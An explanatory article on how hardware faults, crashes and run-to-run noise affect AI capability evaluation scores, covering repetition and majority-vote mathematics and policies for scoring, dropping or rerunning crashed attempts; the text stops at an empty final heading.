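# How many repeated runs make an AI evaluation reliable when hardware can fail

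## What an evaluation run is and how it can go wrong

A capability evaluation tests how well an AI model performs a kind of task, such as answering graduate-level science questions or repairing software. An evaluator, who may work for the model's developer or an outside body, gives the model a fixed set of questions, marks the answers and reports the share that are correct. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that these scores now shape decisions about which models to release, fund and deploy.

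The same model given the same questions twice will often get scores that differ by a point or two. One reason is that models choose their words partly at random. Another is that computers can fail, sometimes with an obvious crash and sometimes without any sign. Engineers have long dealt with unreliable computations by estimating how often they fail and repeating them until the remaining chance of error is small enough. How well this works for an evaluation depends on why the scores differ. Random variation averages out over many runs, and an evaluator can rerun a job that crashed. But a chip with a lasting fault may make the same mistake every time, so ten runs may agree because they all contain the same error.

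### From prompt to score

Most evaluations today are automated, meaning that nobody judges the individual answers by hand. *Best Practice* (2026) uses this definition. It is a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya.

To test a model on a multiple-choice question, a program called the evaluation harness sends it the text of the question, known as the prompt. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) describes how the model then produces its answer. An ordinary processor splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them to a graphics chip (GPU). In the "prefill" stage, the model processes all of these tokens, produces the first token of its answer and stores its intermediate results in a cache. In the "decode" stage, it produces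 one more token per step, with each new token fed back in as input, so a wrong token early in an answer becomes part of the input for everything after it. The processor then turns the tokens back into text. Nearly all of the work is multiplying large matrices on the GPU.

A grader then marks the answer. For multiple choice, the grader can be a few lines of code that compare letters. For an essay, it may be a second language model with a marking scheme, whose own verdicts can vary. An attempt is one try by the model at one question, and a run is one pass over the whole question set. Some evaluators call an attempt a "trial", and some software calls a repeated pass an "epoch". The score of a run is usually the plain average of the marks. With 500 questions, each question counts for 0.2 percentage points.

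### When the model is an agent

An agent is a model that works in a loop, issuing a command and using the result to choose its next step. The evaluator has to supply tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and a safe place to use them. This is normally a container, an isolated environment on a computer with its own files and memory limit. The loop ends when the agent signals that it has finished or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

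Grading also changes, because the grader has to check the result of the agent's actions. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that books flights. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the grader should look for a reservation in the airline's database. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, the agent receives a bug report from a real software project. Its repair passes only if the tests that failed before now succeed and the other tests still do.

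All of this makes an attempt long. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and their totals imply an average of roughly 426,000 tokens and 31 tool calls per attempt. Attempts on newer tests can be much longer. Terminal-Bench 4.0, which sets agents software work in a command-line environment, allows up to eight hours per task, and its maintainers report that Anthropic's Opus 5 model used 6.5 billion tokens on its leaderboard run. That version has only 66 tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, so each task accounts for about 1.5 percentage points of the score. Long attempts leave more time for the infrastructure to malfunction, and with so few tasks, a malfunction on one of them can noticeably change the score.

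### One run, many chips

AI models run on accelerators, such as GPUs and Google's TPUs. A large model does not fit on one accelerator. *Parallelism and Scaling*, part of the manual for vLLM, an open-source program that serves models, describes two ways to spread a model out. Engineers can split the work inside each layer among several chips, or they can place successive groups of layers on different machines. With two machines of eight GPUs each, engineers commonly do both, so the model occupies all sixteen GPUs. As an example of a larger deployment, *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites DeepSeek V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, whose deployment needed at least 320 GPUs for the decode stage alone.

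A replica is one complete copy of the model, together with the group of accelerators that serves it. A busy service runs several replicas behind a single address and shares incoming requests among them. vLLM's *Data Parallel Deployment* includes an example with eight GPUs, split into four replicas of two GPUs each. An evaluator who sends 500 questions to that address will get answers from all four replicas, normally without knowing which replica produced which answer. If one of the eight GPUs is faulty and the load is even, about a quarter of the answers will have passed through the faulty GPU.

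Requests do not always land on replicas at random. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that Anthropic routes follow-up requests to the server that handled the earlier ones, so a conversation that starts on a bad server tends to stay there. An agent makes dozens of requests per attempt, so a whole attempt could run on one faulty machine.

The other complication is mixture-of-experts models. These contain many sub-networks, called "experts", and send each token through only a few of them. Engineers often copy the rest of such a model several times but let all the copies share one pool of experts. The copies are then not independent, and the whole arrangement is a single replica by the definition above. A faulty chip in the shared pool can affect requests from every copy, but only for tokens that need the experts on that chip.

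### Wrong answers and failed runs

Suppose a model answers B when the correct answer is C, and every machine involved worked properly. The evaluation is meant to count errors like this. An evaluator who threw the answer out, or repeated the question until the model got it right, would inflate the score. Now suppose the container briefly ran out of memory and the system shut it down halfway through the task. The model gets zero again, but this zero is no evidence about what the model can do.

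A failed run is one whose result is invalid because the infrastructure malfunctioned. Usually the malfunction spoils individual attempts, and the run fails when those attempts are averaged in as wrong answers. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that when the company was setting up Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own cluster, as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

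Machine faults are not always easy to tell apart from poor choices by the agent. On one statistics task in the same benchmark, some models began by installing a heavy set of software packages and ran out of memory before writing any of the solution. Other models wrote the mathematics from scratch and stayed within the limit. The crash can defensibly be counted as either kind of failure, and an evaluator has to decide which before seeing the scores. Refusals raise a similar problem. A model that declines a task on working machines has produced a valid result, even if its score of zero reflects its safeguards more than its skill.

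Evaluators tell the two kinds of zero apart by reading the logs, the step-by-step records of what the model and its tools did. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) is a guide to this work by researchers from the British and American government AI institutes, the evaluation group METR and Princeton University. It includes looking for causes outside the model's control, such as unavailable tools. Such causes can have a large effect on results. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases in which errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks, and one in which a scoring bug led to a 16% underestimate for a Claude model.

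Logs help only when a fault leaves a trace in them. In August 2025, Anthropic introduced a software error on some of its TPU servers that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belonged in the answer. A few users who asked questions in English saw Thai characters in the replies. The chips were fine, but a silent hardware fault could look much the same to users, giving them a complete response with some wrong tokens and no error message. Anthropic's own evaluations missed this bug and two others from the same weeks, partly because, the company writes, Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

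One partial defence is to compare a new score with a published one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends this to detect when a provider is serving a degraded model. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes a version in use, where contributors run part of an evaluation and investigate if the result differs from the reference by more than 5%. A tolerance that wide will catch a badly broken server, but probably not a chip that spoils one answer in a hundred.

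### Four things that change a score between runs

If the model, the questions and the settings stay the same, a score can still change for four reasons.

- Random sampling: the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one of them. If B has a probability of 70% and C has 30%, about three attempts in ten will answer C.
- Order of arithmetic: chips round their results as they go, so the same numbers added in a different order can give a different total. In arithmetic that keeps four digits, 1000 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 1000 from left to right, but to 1001 if the two small numbers go first.
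- Visible failures: a crash, a timeout, a killed container or a reported hardware error stops an attempt and leaves a record. A machine restarts in the sixth hour of an eight-hour task, say, and the harness logs a lost connection.
- Silent data corruption: the hardware returns a wrong result and raises no error signal. A damaged circuit gives 13 for 3 × 4, the model picks a different token, and the attempt carries on as if nothing had happened. A chip with a lasting fault of this kind is a defective accelerator, even if it corrupts only a small share of its computations.

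Sampling and the order of arithmetic are normal behaviour on healthy machines, and they are the main sources of run-to-run noise. Setting the "temperature", which controls how random the draw is, to zero makes the software always take the most likely token, but it does not remove this noise. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agent set-ups ten times, some of them at temperature zero. The gap between a set-up's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and temperature zero did not make the scores steadier.

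### Three meanings of "reliable"

The number of runs needed depends on what the evaluator wants to be sure of, and people use "reliable" to mean at least three different things.

Reliability can mean that the score on a benchmark's exact questions is stable. One of the agents in the study of SWE-bench Verified averaged 31.4% over ten runs, but single runs ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%, so a team that did only one run could have reported either extreme. Averaging over more runs narrows this uncertainty, and enough runs can make it as small as needed. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the US standards agency's work on evaluation statistics, calls the quantity that this average estimates "benchmark accuracy". It is the right target when the questions themselves are what matters. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test with a published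 list of questions. A stable score can still be wrong, because a defective accelerator could lower every run by the same amount.

More often the evaluator wants to know whether the score would hold on new questions of the same kind, which NIST calls "generalized accuracy". If a model gives identical answers every time and gets 50 of 100 questions right, a thousand runs will all give 50. But the 100 questions are only a sample of those the evaluator might have asked, and the typical deviation for a sample of that size is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 5 questions. This is question noise, the uncertainty that comes from having a finite set of questions, and reducing it takes more questions rather than more runs.

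The last sense of "reliable" is that a difference between two models is real. Suppose a second model gets 52 of those 100 questions right, 2 more than the first. If the two models succeed on unrelated questions, the choice of questions could easily produce that lead by luck, a point Wang makes with nearly the same numbers. If the models tend to find the same questions hard, as similar models do, the evaluator can make a paired comparison, question by question, which cancels out much of the luck of an easy or hard set. The number of runs needed depends mostly on the size of the difference. A gap of ten points may be clear after one run of each model, while a gap of one point may need many runs and more questions.

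The same two models can differ in one of these senses but not in another. NIST found that pairs of models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on a graduate-level science test but not in generalized accuracy. In such cases, one model did better on the test's questions, but there wasn't good evidence that it was better at that kind of question. Comparisons can also mislead because the two models may not have run under the same conditions. For agent tests that involve programming, Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead of less than 3 points until the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups, because such a lead may come from running one model on a machine with more resources.

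## The rule of repeating until the chance of error is small enough

Suppose a program multiplies two large numbers on an unreliable computer. Each run fails with probability p and otherwise gives the right product. The user chooses the largest chance of error they will accept, usually written δ (delta), and repeats the run until the chance of error is at most δ. The number of runs depends on p, on δ and on whether the user can tell a failed run from a correct one.

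### The arithmetic of repetition

If the computer crashes when it fails, or if a quick check exposes a wrong product, the user can discard each failed run and try again until one succeeds. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance that all k runs fail is pᵏ. To keep that chance at or below δ, k must be at least ln(δ)/ln(p), rounded up. With δ = 0.001, that is 3 runs when p = 0.1 and 10 when p = 0.5. The average number of runs is lower because the user stops at the first good one. It is 1/(1 − p), or about 1.1 when p = 0.1.

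Now suppose a wrong product looks like any other number. The user can do an odd number of runs and take a majority vote. In the worst case, all the failed runs return the same wrong product, so the vote errs whenever more than half of the runs fail. With three runs, there are three ways for exactly two to fail, each with probability p²(1 − p), and one way for all three to fail, with probability p³. The total is 3p² − 2p³, which is 2.8% when p = 0.1. For any odd k, the chance of error is the sum of

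C(k, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ⁱ

over every i from (k + 1)/2 to k, where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose which i runs fail.

The sum is tedious by hand, but there is a simple upper limit. Take any particular sequence of k runs in which most fail. If p is below one half, turning a failure into a success makes the sequence more likely, so its probability is at most that of an even split, (p(1 − p)) to the power k/2. There are 2ᵏ possible sequences, so the vote errs with probability at most

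(2√(p(1 − p)))ᵏ

This is the Chernoff bound for a majority vote. With p = 0.1 it equals 0.6ᵏ, which is below 0.001 at 15 runs. The exact sum is below 0.001 at 9 runs, three times as many as are needed when failures are recognisable. Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser limit, e to the power −2k(½ − p)², which shows clearly how the number of runs needed rises as p approaches one half. With p = 0.4, guaranteeing the same δ by this limit takes 347 runs.

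| Chance that one run fails | All 3 runs fail | Majority of 3 is wrong | Majority of 5 is wrong | Majority of 9 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.001% | below 0.00001% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 2.8% | 0.86% | 0.09% |
| 30% | 2.7% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 9.9% |
| 40% | 6.4% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| 60% | 21.6% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% |

In the last row, the vote does worse than a single run, and adding voters makes it worse again.

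The user can also repeat the evaluation until two outputs match. If the output is only a yes or a no, two of the first three must match, so this rule gives the same result as a majority of three but sometimes needs only two runs. When each run fails with probability p = 0.1, it errs 2.8% of the time and takes about 2.2 runs on average. The rule errs much less often when the output is a long number, because two failed runs rarely produce the same wrong digits. Let c be the chance that they do. Before the second good run, there are on average 3(p/(1 − p))² pairs of failed runs, so the user accepts a wrong output with probability at most 3c(p/(1 − p))². If p = 0.1 and c = 0.01, this bound is about 0.04%, and the average is still about 2.2 runs. The advantage over yes-or-no outputs disappears if failures tend to produce the same wrong number.

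### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Long before electronic computers, makers of mathematical tables had two people work out each number separately and waited for their results to match, though the two sometimes made the same mistake. According to *Automatic Computation*, a study of Charles Babbage's methods, the idea that his calculating engines were the solution to errors in tables goes back to an 1834 article by Dionysius Lardner.

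The mathematics of voting machines goes back to John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures that he published in 1956. He proposed feeding the same data into three identical machines and taking the majority result as true. He also allowed for faults in the component that counts the votes. If each machine errs with probability η and the voter with probability ε, the final output errs with probability

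ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

With a perfect voter, this is the formula for a majority of three. If each machine errs 10% of the time and the voter errs 1% of the time, the chance of a wrong output is 3.7%, compared with 2.8% for a perfect voter. Adding machines cannot bring that chance below 1%, because the voter's errors go straight into the output.

Von Neumann avoided relying on a single last component by replacing each wire with a bundle of wires and reading the bundle as "yes" only if nearly all of them carried a signal. He worked out an example for a machine with 2,500 vacuum tubes, assuming that the basic components fail once in 200 operations. To run for eight hours between errors, the machine would need bundles of about 14,000 wires, which he said was hopeless in 1952. But a quarter more wires would have made the machine 1,600 times more reliable, and repetition typically improves reliability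 this quickly when its assumptions hold.

Three copies were few enough for engineers to build, as in SAPO, a Czechoslovak computer that ran from 1957 to 1960. It took the majority result of its three arithmetic units and repeated the operation if all three differed. In *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) worked out where in a computer to take the majority vote. They had in mind space and military computers whose broken parts nobody could replace, so they dealt with permanent failures, whereas von Neumann had dealt mostly with temporary ones.

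Lyons and Vanderkulk's main example is a computer that has to work for as long as its average time to failure. Under the usual assumption of a constant failure rate, it survives that long only 37% of the time. Three such computers with a majority vote do worse, at 31%, because each one is more likely to fail than not. But if the designers divide the computer into 60 modules and triplicate each one with its own voters, the whole survives about 95% of the time. The components are no better than before, but each vote is now among modules that rarely fail. Lyons and Vanderkulk concluded that redundancy greatly improves a system only if it is already reliable.

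### Repetition in software

*Probabilistic Algorithm for Testing Primality* (Rabin, 1980) describes a test in which the computer is assumed to work and the uncertainty comes from the algorithm. To test whether n is prime, the algorithm picks a random number b below n and does a calculation that may prove that n is composite, meaning not prime. Part of the calculation uses the fact that if n is prime, b to the power n − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. With n = 15 and b = 2, the remainder is 4, so 15 is not prime. Rabin proved that for any composite n above 4, at least three quarters of the possible choices of b prove that n is composite. The chance that a composite number passes the test for k independent choices of b is therefore less than 1 in 4ᵏ, which for k = 30 is less than one in a billion billion.

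Rabin's guarantee is unusually strong because the algorithm makes its own random choices, so the trials are independent by design, and the limit holds for every n. A verdict of "not prime" needs no repetition, since it is always right "barring computational error". Rabin adds that one error in a billion billion is small compared with how often real computers make mistakes. After enough trials, then, nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the hardware, and drawing more values of b cannot correct a computer that multiplies incorrectly.

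Other randomised algorithms can err in both directions, so their users need to take a majority vote over repeated runs. This works even with quite a poor algorithm. If each run has a one-in-three chance of error, the Chernoff bound guarantees that the majority of 235 runs will have less than a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong.

*BOINC* (Anderson, 2019) describes software that sends scientific jobs to about 700,000 volunteers' computers and phones, where hardware errors are a practical concern. Its server can give each job to two unrelated devices and accept the result if they agree. If they disagree, it sends the job to more devices, one at a time, until enough results match or it reaches a limit. Running each job at least twice cuts the useful capacity by at least half, so BOINC can make only occasional checks on devices with a long record of correct results.

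BOINC's designers also had to decide what counts as agreement. Processors and mathematical libraries round numbers differently, so two healthy computers can return different but equally valid results. Scientists can set a tolerance for programs in which the differences stay small. In most physical simulations the differences grow, so BOINC sends every copy of a job to computers with hardware and software similar enough that healthy ones will return identical results.

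The amount of extra work that matching requires depends heavily on how many machines are bad. Sarmenta's *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation* models volunteers who deliberately send in false results. If a share f of them do so, waiting for m matching results leaves an error rate of roughly (af)ᵐ, where a is between 1.7 and 4. For two matching results, a = 1.7 gives about 3f², in line with the formula for a majority of three. When f is small, the error rate falls quickly as m grows. But when a fifth of the volunteers are saboteurs, Sarmenta estimated that reaching an error rate of one in a million would take more than 32 times the original work.

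The same method works on language models, given the right kind of task. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 1% of moves wrong can expect to fail after about 100. The researchers gave every move to a fresh call to the model, repeated the call, and accepted a move once it was k votes ahead of any other. In the worst case, where all the wrong calls suggest the same move, the accepted move is wrong with probability

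pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 1%, a lead of three votes leaves about one error per million moves, so the chance of finishing a 20-disk puzzle without error is only 34%. A lead of four votes raises it to 99%. The researchers also threw out responses with warning signs such as bad formatting, because these signs often accompanied errors that several calls might share. Their system completed more than a million moves without a mistake.

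### What the rule assumes

The calculations above rest on four assumptions:

- There is one right output. Every good run returns it, so if two runs disagree, at least one of them has failed.
- The user knows p, or at least an upper limit on it. If p is 10% when the user believes it is 1%, a majority of three errs 2.8% of the time instead of 0.03%, over 90 times as often.
- For majority voting, p is below one half. When the wrong outputs differ from one another, it is enough for the right output to be more common than any single wrong one.
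- The runs fail independently. If one fault spoils every run, k runs are no better than one.

Von Neumann called a fixed error probability unrealistic, since a real component may fail more often on some inputs than on others, change over time, and differ from its neighbour. Independence is also harder to get from software than from hardware. Lyons and Vanderkulk's three modules are physically separate, so a permanent fault in one leaves the other two working, whereas a permanent fault in a single machine can affect all three runs on it.

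An evaluator can use measurements to put limits on p and use different machines to make the runs more independent, though neither is easy. But the assumption of one right output does not hold for an ordinary evaluation, even when every machine works perfectly.

### Why voting does not carry over to scores

If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 30%, two attempts on healthy machines will disagree 42% of the time. With 500 such questions, two healthy runs would differ on about 210 of them, so an evaluator waiting for two identical runs would wait practically forever. Comparing only the final scores doesn't help. If healthy scores typically deviate from their average by one percentage point, or five questions, two runs will tie by luck about 6% of the time. Neither a tie nor a small gap therefore shows whether the hardware worked.

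BOINC's solution of using equivalent computers is not enough here, because the software chooses tokens at random even on identical chips. To make disagreement between runs informative, the evaluator would also have to fix the random choices and the order of arithmetic, and the repeat would then test the machine.

Scores from repeated runs should be averaged rather than put to a vote. If three healthy runs score 30.2%, 31.0% and 31.8%, there is no majority, and all three are valid evidence of the model's average performance, which is what the evaluator wants to measure. Averaging improves accuracy much more slowly than voting, however. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs, whereas the error of a good vote shrinks exponentially.

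The median is the closest thing to a vote on numerical scores. If three runs score 31.0%, 31.4% and 12.0%, the average is 24.8% but the median is 31.0%, which is probably closer to the true score. However, a run that bad is easy to notice without calculating the median, and the median doesn't correct a fault that lowers every score by half a point, because it falls by the same amount.

The remaining option is to take a vote on the answers to each question before marking them. This can be done, and developers often do it to improve a model's results, but it changes what is being measured. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026), a study of how well small models identify the person or thing a name refers to, uses two standard measures of repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, which is the success rate for a user who can recognise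 a right answer on sight. For a user who can't, the relevant measure is Maj@k, the chance that the majority vote of the k attempts is correct.

The measures can differ widely. If a model gets a question right 30% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, its average score will be about 30%. With nine attempts, its Pass@9 is 96% and its Maj@9 is 10%. These would be very different findings for an evaluator who wants to know whether a model is capable of something dangerous.

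Majority voting pushes the success rate on each question towards 0% or 100%, depending on whether the model's most common answer is right. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) cites a result by Cordero-Encinar and Duncan on how reliably a majority vote recovers that answer. More votes make the most common answer easier to identify, but it may still be wrong. If a model has a 70% success rate on half of a test's questions and 40% on the other half, single attempts average 55%. With nine votes per question and one common wrong answer to each, the first half rises to 90% and the second falls to 27%, for a score of 58%. For this reason, *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) treats the accuracy of single answers and the accuracy of the consensus as separate quantities.

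The gain from voting over several runs varies widely between experiments. *Rating Roulette* (2025) tested language models as graders and found that the consensus of three runs agreed with human judgments better than a single run did on average. For two of the models, the consensus beat even the best of the three runs. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that voting added at most 2 percentage points for agents, compared with the 5 to 17 points that earlier work had reported for models answering in one go. The paper attributes this to early wrong actions, which commit an agent to the wrong path, so its attempts often end in the same wrong answer. Because the gain varies, an evaluator can't estimate single-run performance by subtracting a standard amount from a voted score.

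A vote belongs in the evaluation if the product also uses one. A model combined with a voting procedure achieved the million moves in the Towers of Hanoi, and anyone who plans to use that combination should test it. The result does not measure how often the model alone gets a move right.

Repeating crashed attempts does carry over to AI evaluations, because a crash is recognisable whatever the model would have answered. Container errors hit up to 6% of attempts while Anthropic was setting up Terminal-Bench 2.0. At that rate, if the errors are independent, three tries at a task will all crash only about 0.02% of the time. Rerunning wrong answers as well would inflate the score. A model with a 30% chance of success on each try would score 66% if it got up to two more tries whenever its first answer was wrong.

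## Crashes, timeouts and other failures that can be seen

Visible failures leave a record, so an evaluator can count them and repeat the attempts. For example, if 26 of 445 attempts crash, the crash rate is 5.8%, give or take about a point. But replacing crashed attempts with new ones gives the right score only if the crashed attempts were as likely to succeed as the ones that finished, which is often not the case.

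### Anthropic's test of resource limits

The most detailed measurements come from Anthropic, whose engineers noticed that their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard because of how their cluster enforced limits on memory and processors. Container software can reserve an amount of memory for a container and set a ceiling above which it kills the container. Anthropic's cluster used the benchmark's recommended figure for both, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. The leaderboard's provider let containers exceed their allocation temporarily.

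The engineers then ran the same Claude model, with the same harness and tasks, under six resource settings. These ranged from strict enforcement of the recommended figures to no cap.

| Resource ceiling | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended figure, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended figure | 2.1% | no significant difference (p = 0.40) |
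| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the setting made no difference.

Raising the ceiling to three times the recommended figure cut the error rate by 3.7 percentage points. If the model normally solved 60% of tasks, and solved the attempts that no longer hit errors at the same rate, its score should have risen by about 2.2 points. A rise that small could be within the noise, so the scores alone can't be used to tell whether those attempts succeeded at the usual rate. But Anthropic found that most of the tasks that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway. The agent ran out of memory while exploring and was not on the way to a solution.

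Removing the cap altogether cut errors by another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4. The attempts that no longer ended in an error explain at most 1.6 points of that rise, because each can add at most one success. Anthropic attributes the extra gain to approaches that work only with generous resources, such as installing large packages or running test suites that need a lot of memory.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, as one would expect, since its tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. Other Claude models showed an effect in the same direction on Terminal-Bench, though its size varied. Anthropic has not rigorously tested other companies' models.

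Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify the reservation and the ceiling separately, with the ceiling high enough to prevent accidental crashes but low enough that any change in the score stays within noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a ceiling of three times the recommended figure met both conditions. Harbor, the software that runs Terminal-Bench, has options for setting a reservation alone, a ceiling alone, both or neither, according to its *Managing Resources*.

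### How Terminal-Bench chose its limits

Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method for version 4.0, and Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's study, ran the calibration experiments. The team first gave the tasks far more resources than usual, then chose a reasonable setting that did not affect the final scores. According to Snorkel AI, testing had shown that agents were failing some tasks they could have done with a larger budget.

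With eight hours for every task, the leading models now rarely or never run out of time. Anthropic's Sonnet 5, which used more than three times as many tokens as Opus 5, still did occasionally. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and responses that exceed the output length limit. The maintainers treat any change in an agent's resources as a new major version of the benchmark, which requires rerunning every attempt.

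Using the wrong time limits can invalidate a benchmark score. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) describes an entry from OpenBlock Labs that seemed to qualify for first place. The company had allowed 30 minutes for every task, although most had a five-minute limit. The maintainers removed the score until the company resubmitted with the correct limits. Its agent came first again.

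*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined time limits on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and found that more than half of all failed attempts ended in a timeout. Under the standard limits, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard agent software. Most of the gap disappeared when the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long, because Terminus-2 had mainly been slower. Repeating the test under the standard limits would have measured the 20-point gap more precisely without showing that the time limits caused most of it.

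The same team helped to repair version 2.0. Terminal-Bench (2026) found that eight of its tasks had too few resources for at least one valid approach to finish consistently. The rule for the repair was to provide at least 1.5 times the resources that the reference solution and its tests had needed. This rule is easy to check and ensures that the reference solution can run, but an equally valid solution that needs more resources may still run out. Anthropic's method, which uses the scores of actual agents, is therefore a useful addition.

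### Three ways to score a crashed attempt

An evaluator can score a crashed attempt as zero, drop it or rerun it. In *PAST-Bench*, a test of personal agents, a crashed or timed-out attempt scores zero and *PAST-Bench* (2026) allows no rerun. If a model's true score is s and crashes strike at random at rate f, this policy gives an average score of

s(1 − f)

A model with a true score of 60% would get 56.5% on a cluster where 5.8% of attempts crash, and 59.7% on one where 0.5% crash. The 3-point gap looks like a difference in ability, and averaging more runs on each cluster will not remove it.

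Scoring errors as zero makes sense if the evaluator also wants to measure reliability. Epoch AI, a research group, did this when it compared companies that serve the same open models. It allowed up to three retries and then counted any remaining error as a wrong answer, so unreliable providers got lower scores. For its regular model scores, it clears the errors before publishing, except in pathological cases.

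Dropping crashed attempts changes which tasks count toward the score. MASEval's *Exception Handling*, a guide to software for testing agents, recommends excluding infrastructure failures from the score. In its example, 60 of 100 tasks succeed and 8 are excluded, so the reported score is 60/92, or 65.2%. If all 100 tasks had produced results, the score could have been anywhere from 60% to 68%.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* reports a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, but leaves out 23 of the 500 problems because their solutions did not reliably pass on the company's infrastructure. The score on all 500 would be about 71.5% if the model failed all 23 and about 76.1% if it solved them all.

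In practice, leaving out problems can change a score much less than the theoretical limit. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, the group leaves out 16 problems, which could in theory change a score by 3.2 points. But leaving them out of another leaderboard's results for GPT-5 Mini changed the score only from 59.9% to 59.8%. It also helps that Epoch leaves out the same problems for every model.

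Comparisons between agents are less fair when errors remove different tasks for different agents. *TerminalWorld* (2026) reports error rates of 2.5% to 5.5% across models, counting only failures that happened before the agent could start. The harness could not install other companies' agents in some containers, while Terminus-2 needed no installation. If an evaluator drops the affected attempts, Terminus-2's score will include tasks that are missing from its competitors' scores.

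Rerunning failed attempts keeps every task in the test, but it can take a lot of extra work. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up programs, required 768 scored runs from eight agents, with each run being one attempt at one task. It lists another 345 runs that ended in API failures, infrastructure problems or unexplained errors and received no score. The evaluators replaced these with continuations or new attempts.

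To see how the three policies differ, suppose a test has 50 light tasks, of which the model solves 80%, and 50 heavy tasks, of which it solves 40%. The model's true score is 60%. Ten attempts at heavy tasks then crash.

| Policy | Crashes on heavy tasks are random | Crashed attempts would all have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Score as zero | 56.0% | 60.0% |
| Drop | 62.2% | 66.7% |
| Rerun until the attempt finishes | 60.0% | 65.0% |

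Dropping crashed attempts inflates the score even when the crashes are random, because it removes heavy tasks from the average. Rerunning them fixes this, but it also inflates the score if the crashed attempts would have failed anyway, because the model gets another chance. In that case, scoring them as zero is correct. Anthropic's results under strict limits were probably closer to the right-hand column.

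### Why reruns can inflate a score

Let q be the success rate of attempts that finish on a given task, and r the success rate that the crashed attempts would have had. If a share f of attempts crash, rerunning them changes the expected score on that task by

f(q − r)

If the crashed attempts were typical, r equals q and there is no bias. With f = 5.8%, q = 60% and r = 0, the score is 3.5 points too high. More reruns don't reduce this bias, because each one also tends to replace a failure with a new chance of success.

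Even a fault that has nothing to do with the model can cause this bias, because longer attempts are more likely to be interrupted. Suppose a machine has a 2% chance of failing in each hour. A one-hour attempt finishes 98% of the time, but an eight-hour attempt finishes only 85% of the time. If half of a model's attempts succeed within an hour and the other half run for eight hours and fail, the true success rate is 50%. Rerunning every interrupted attempt from the start gives a measured rate of 53.5%. Continuing from a saved state avoids the bias, because a slow attempt is then finished instead of being replaced by a new one that might be fast.

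The bias can be much larger if the evaluator also reruns timeouts. *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of everyday digital work, allows 50 minutes per turn and retries attempts that time out until one finishes cleanly. Suppose an agent solves a task in time on 30% of attempts, fails in time on 20% and times out on the other 50%. It scores 30% if timeouts count as failures, but 60% if the evaluator keeps rerunning them. Timeouts may be rare with such a generous limit, but rerunning them favours agents that time out.

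*Handling Errors*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, warns about this kind of bias. If certain inputs trigger a bug in an agent, the agent gets more tries at those inputs and may be more likely to succeed on them. The manual advises evaluators to check that the results of retried attempts don't differ significantly from the others.

That check can show that crashes are concentrated on easy or hard questions, but it can miss bias within a question. If an evaluator reruns an attempt until it finishes, the result has the same chance of being correct as a first attempt that finishes on the same question. The success rates will therefore match even if every crashed attempt would have failed. Reading the crashed attempts' logs or, where possible, resuming the attempts with more memory is more informative.

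### Deciding what counts as a fault

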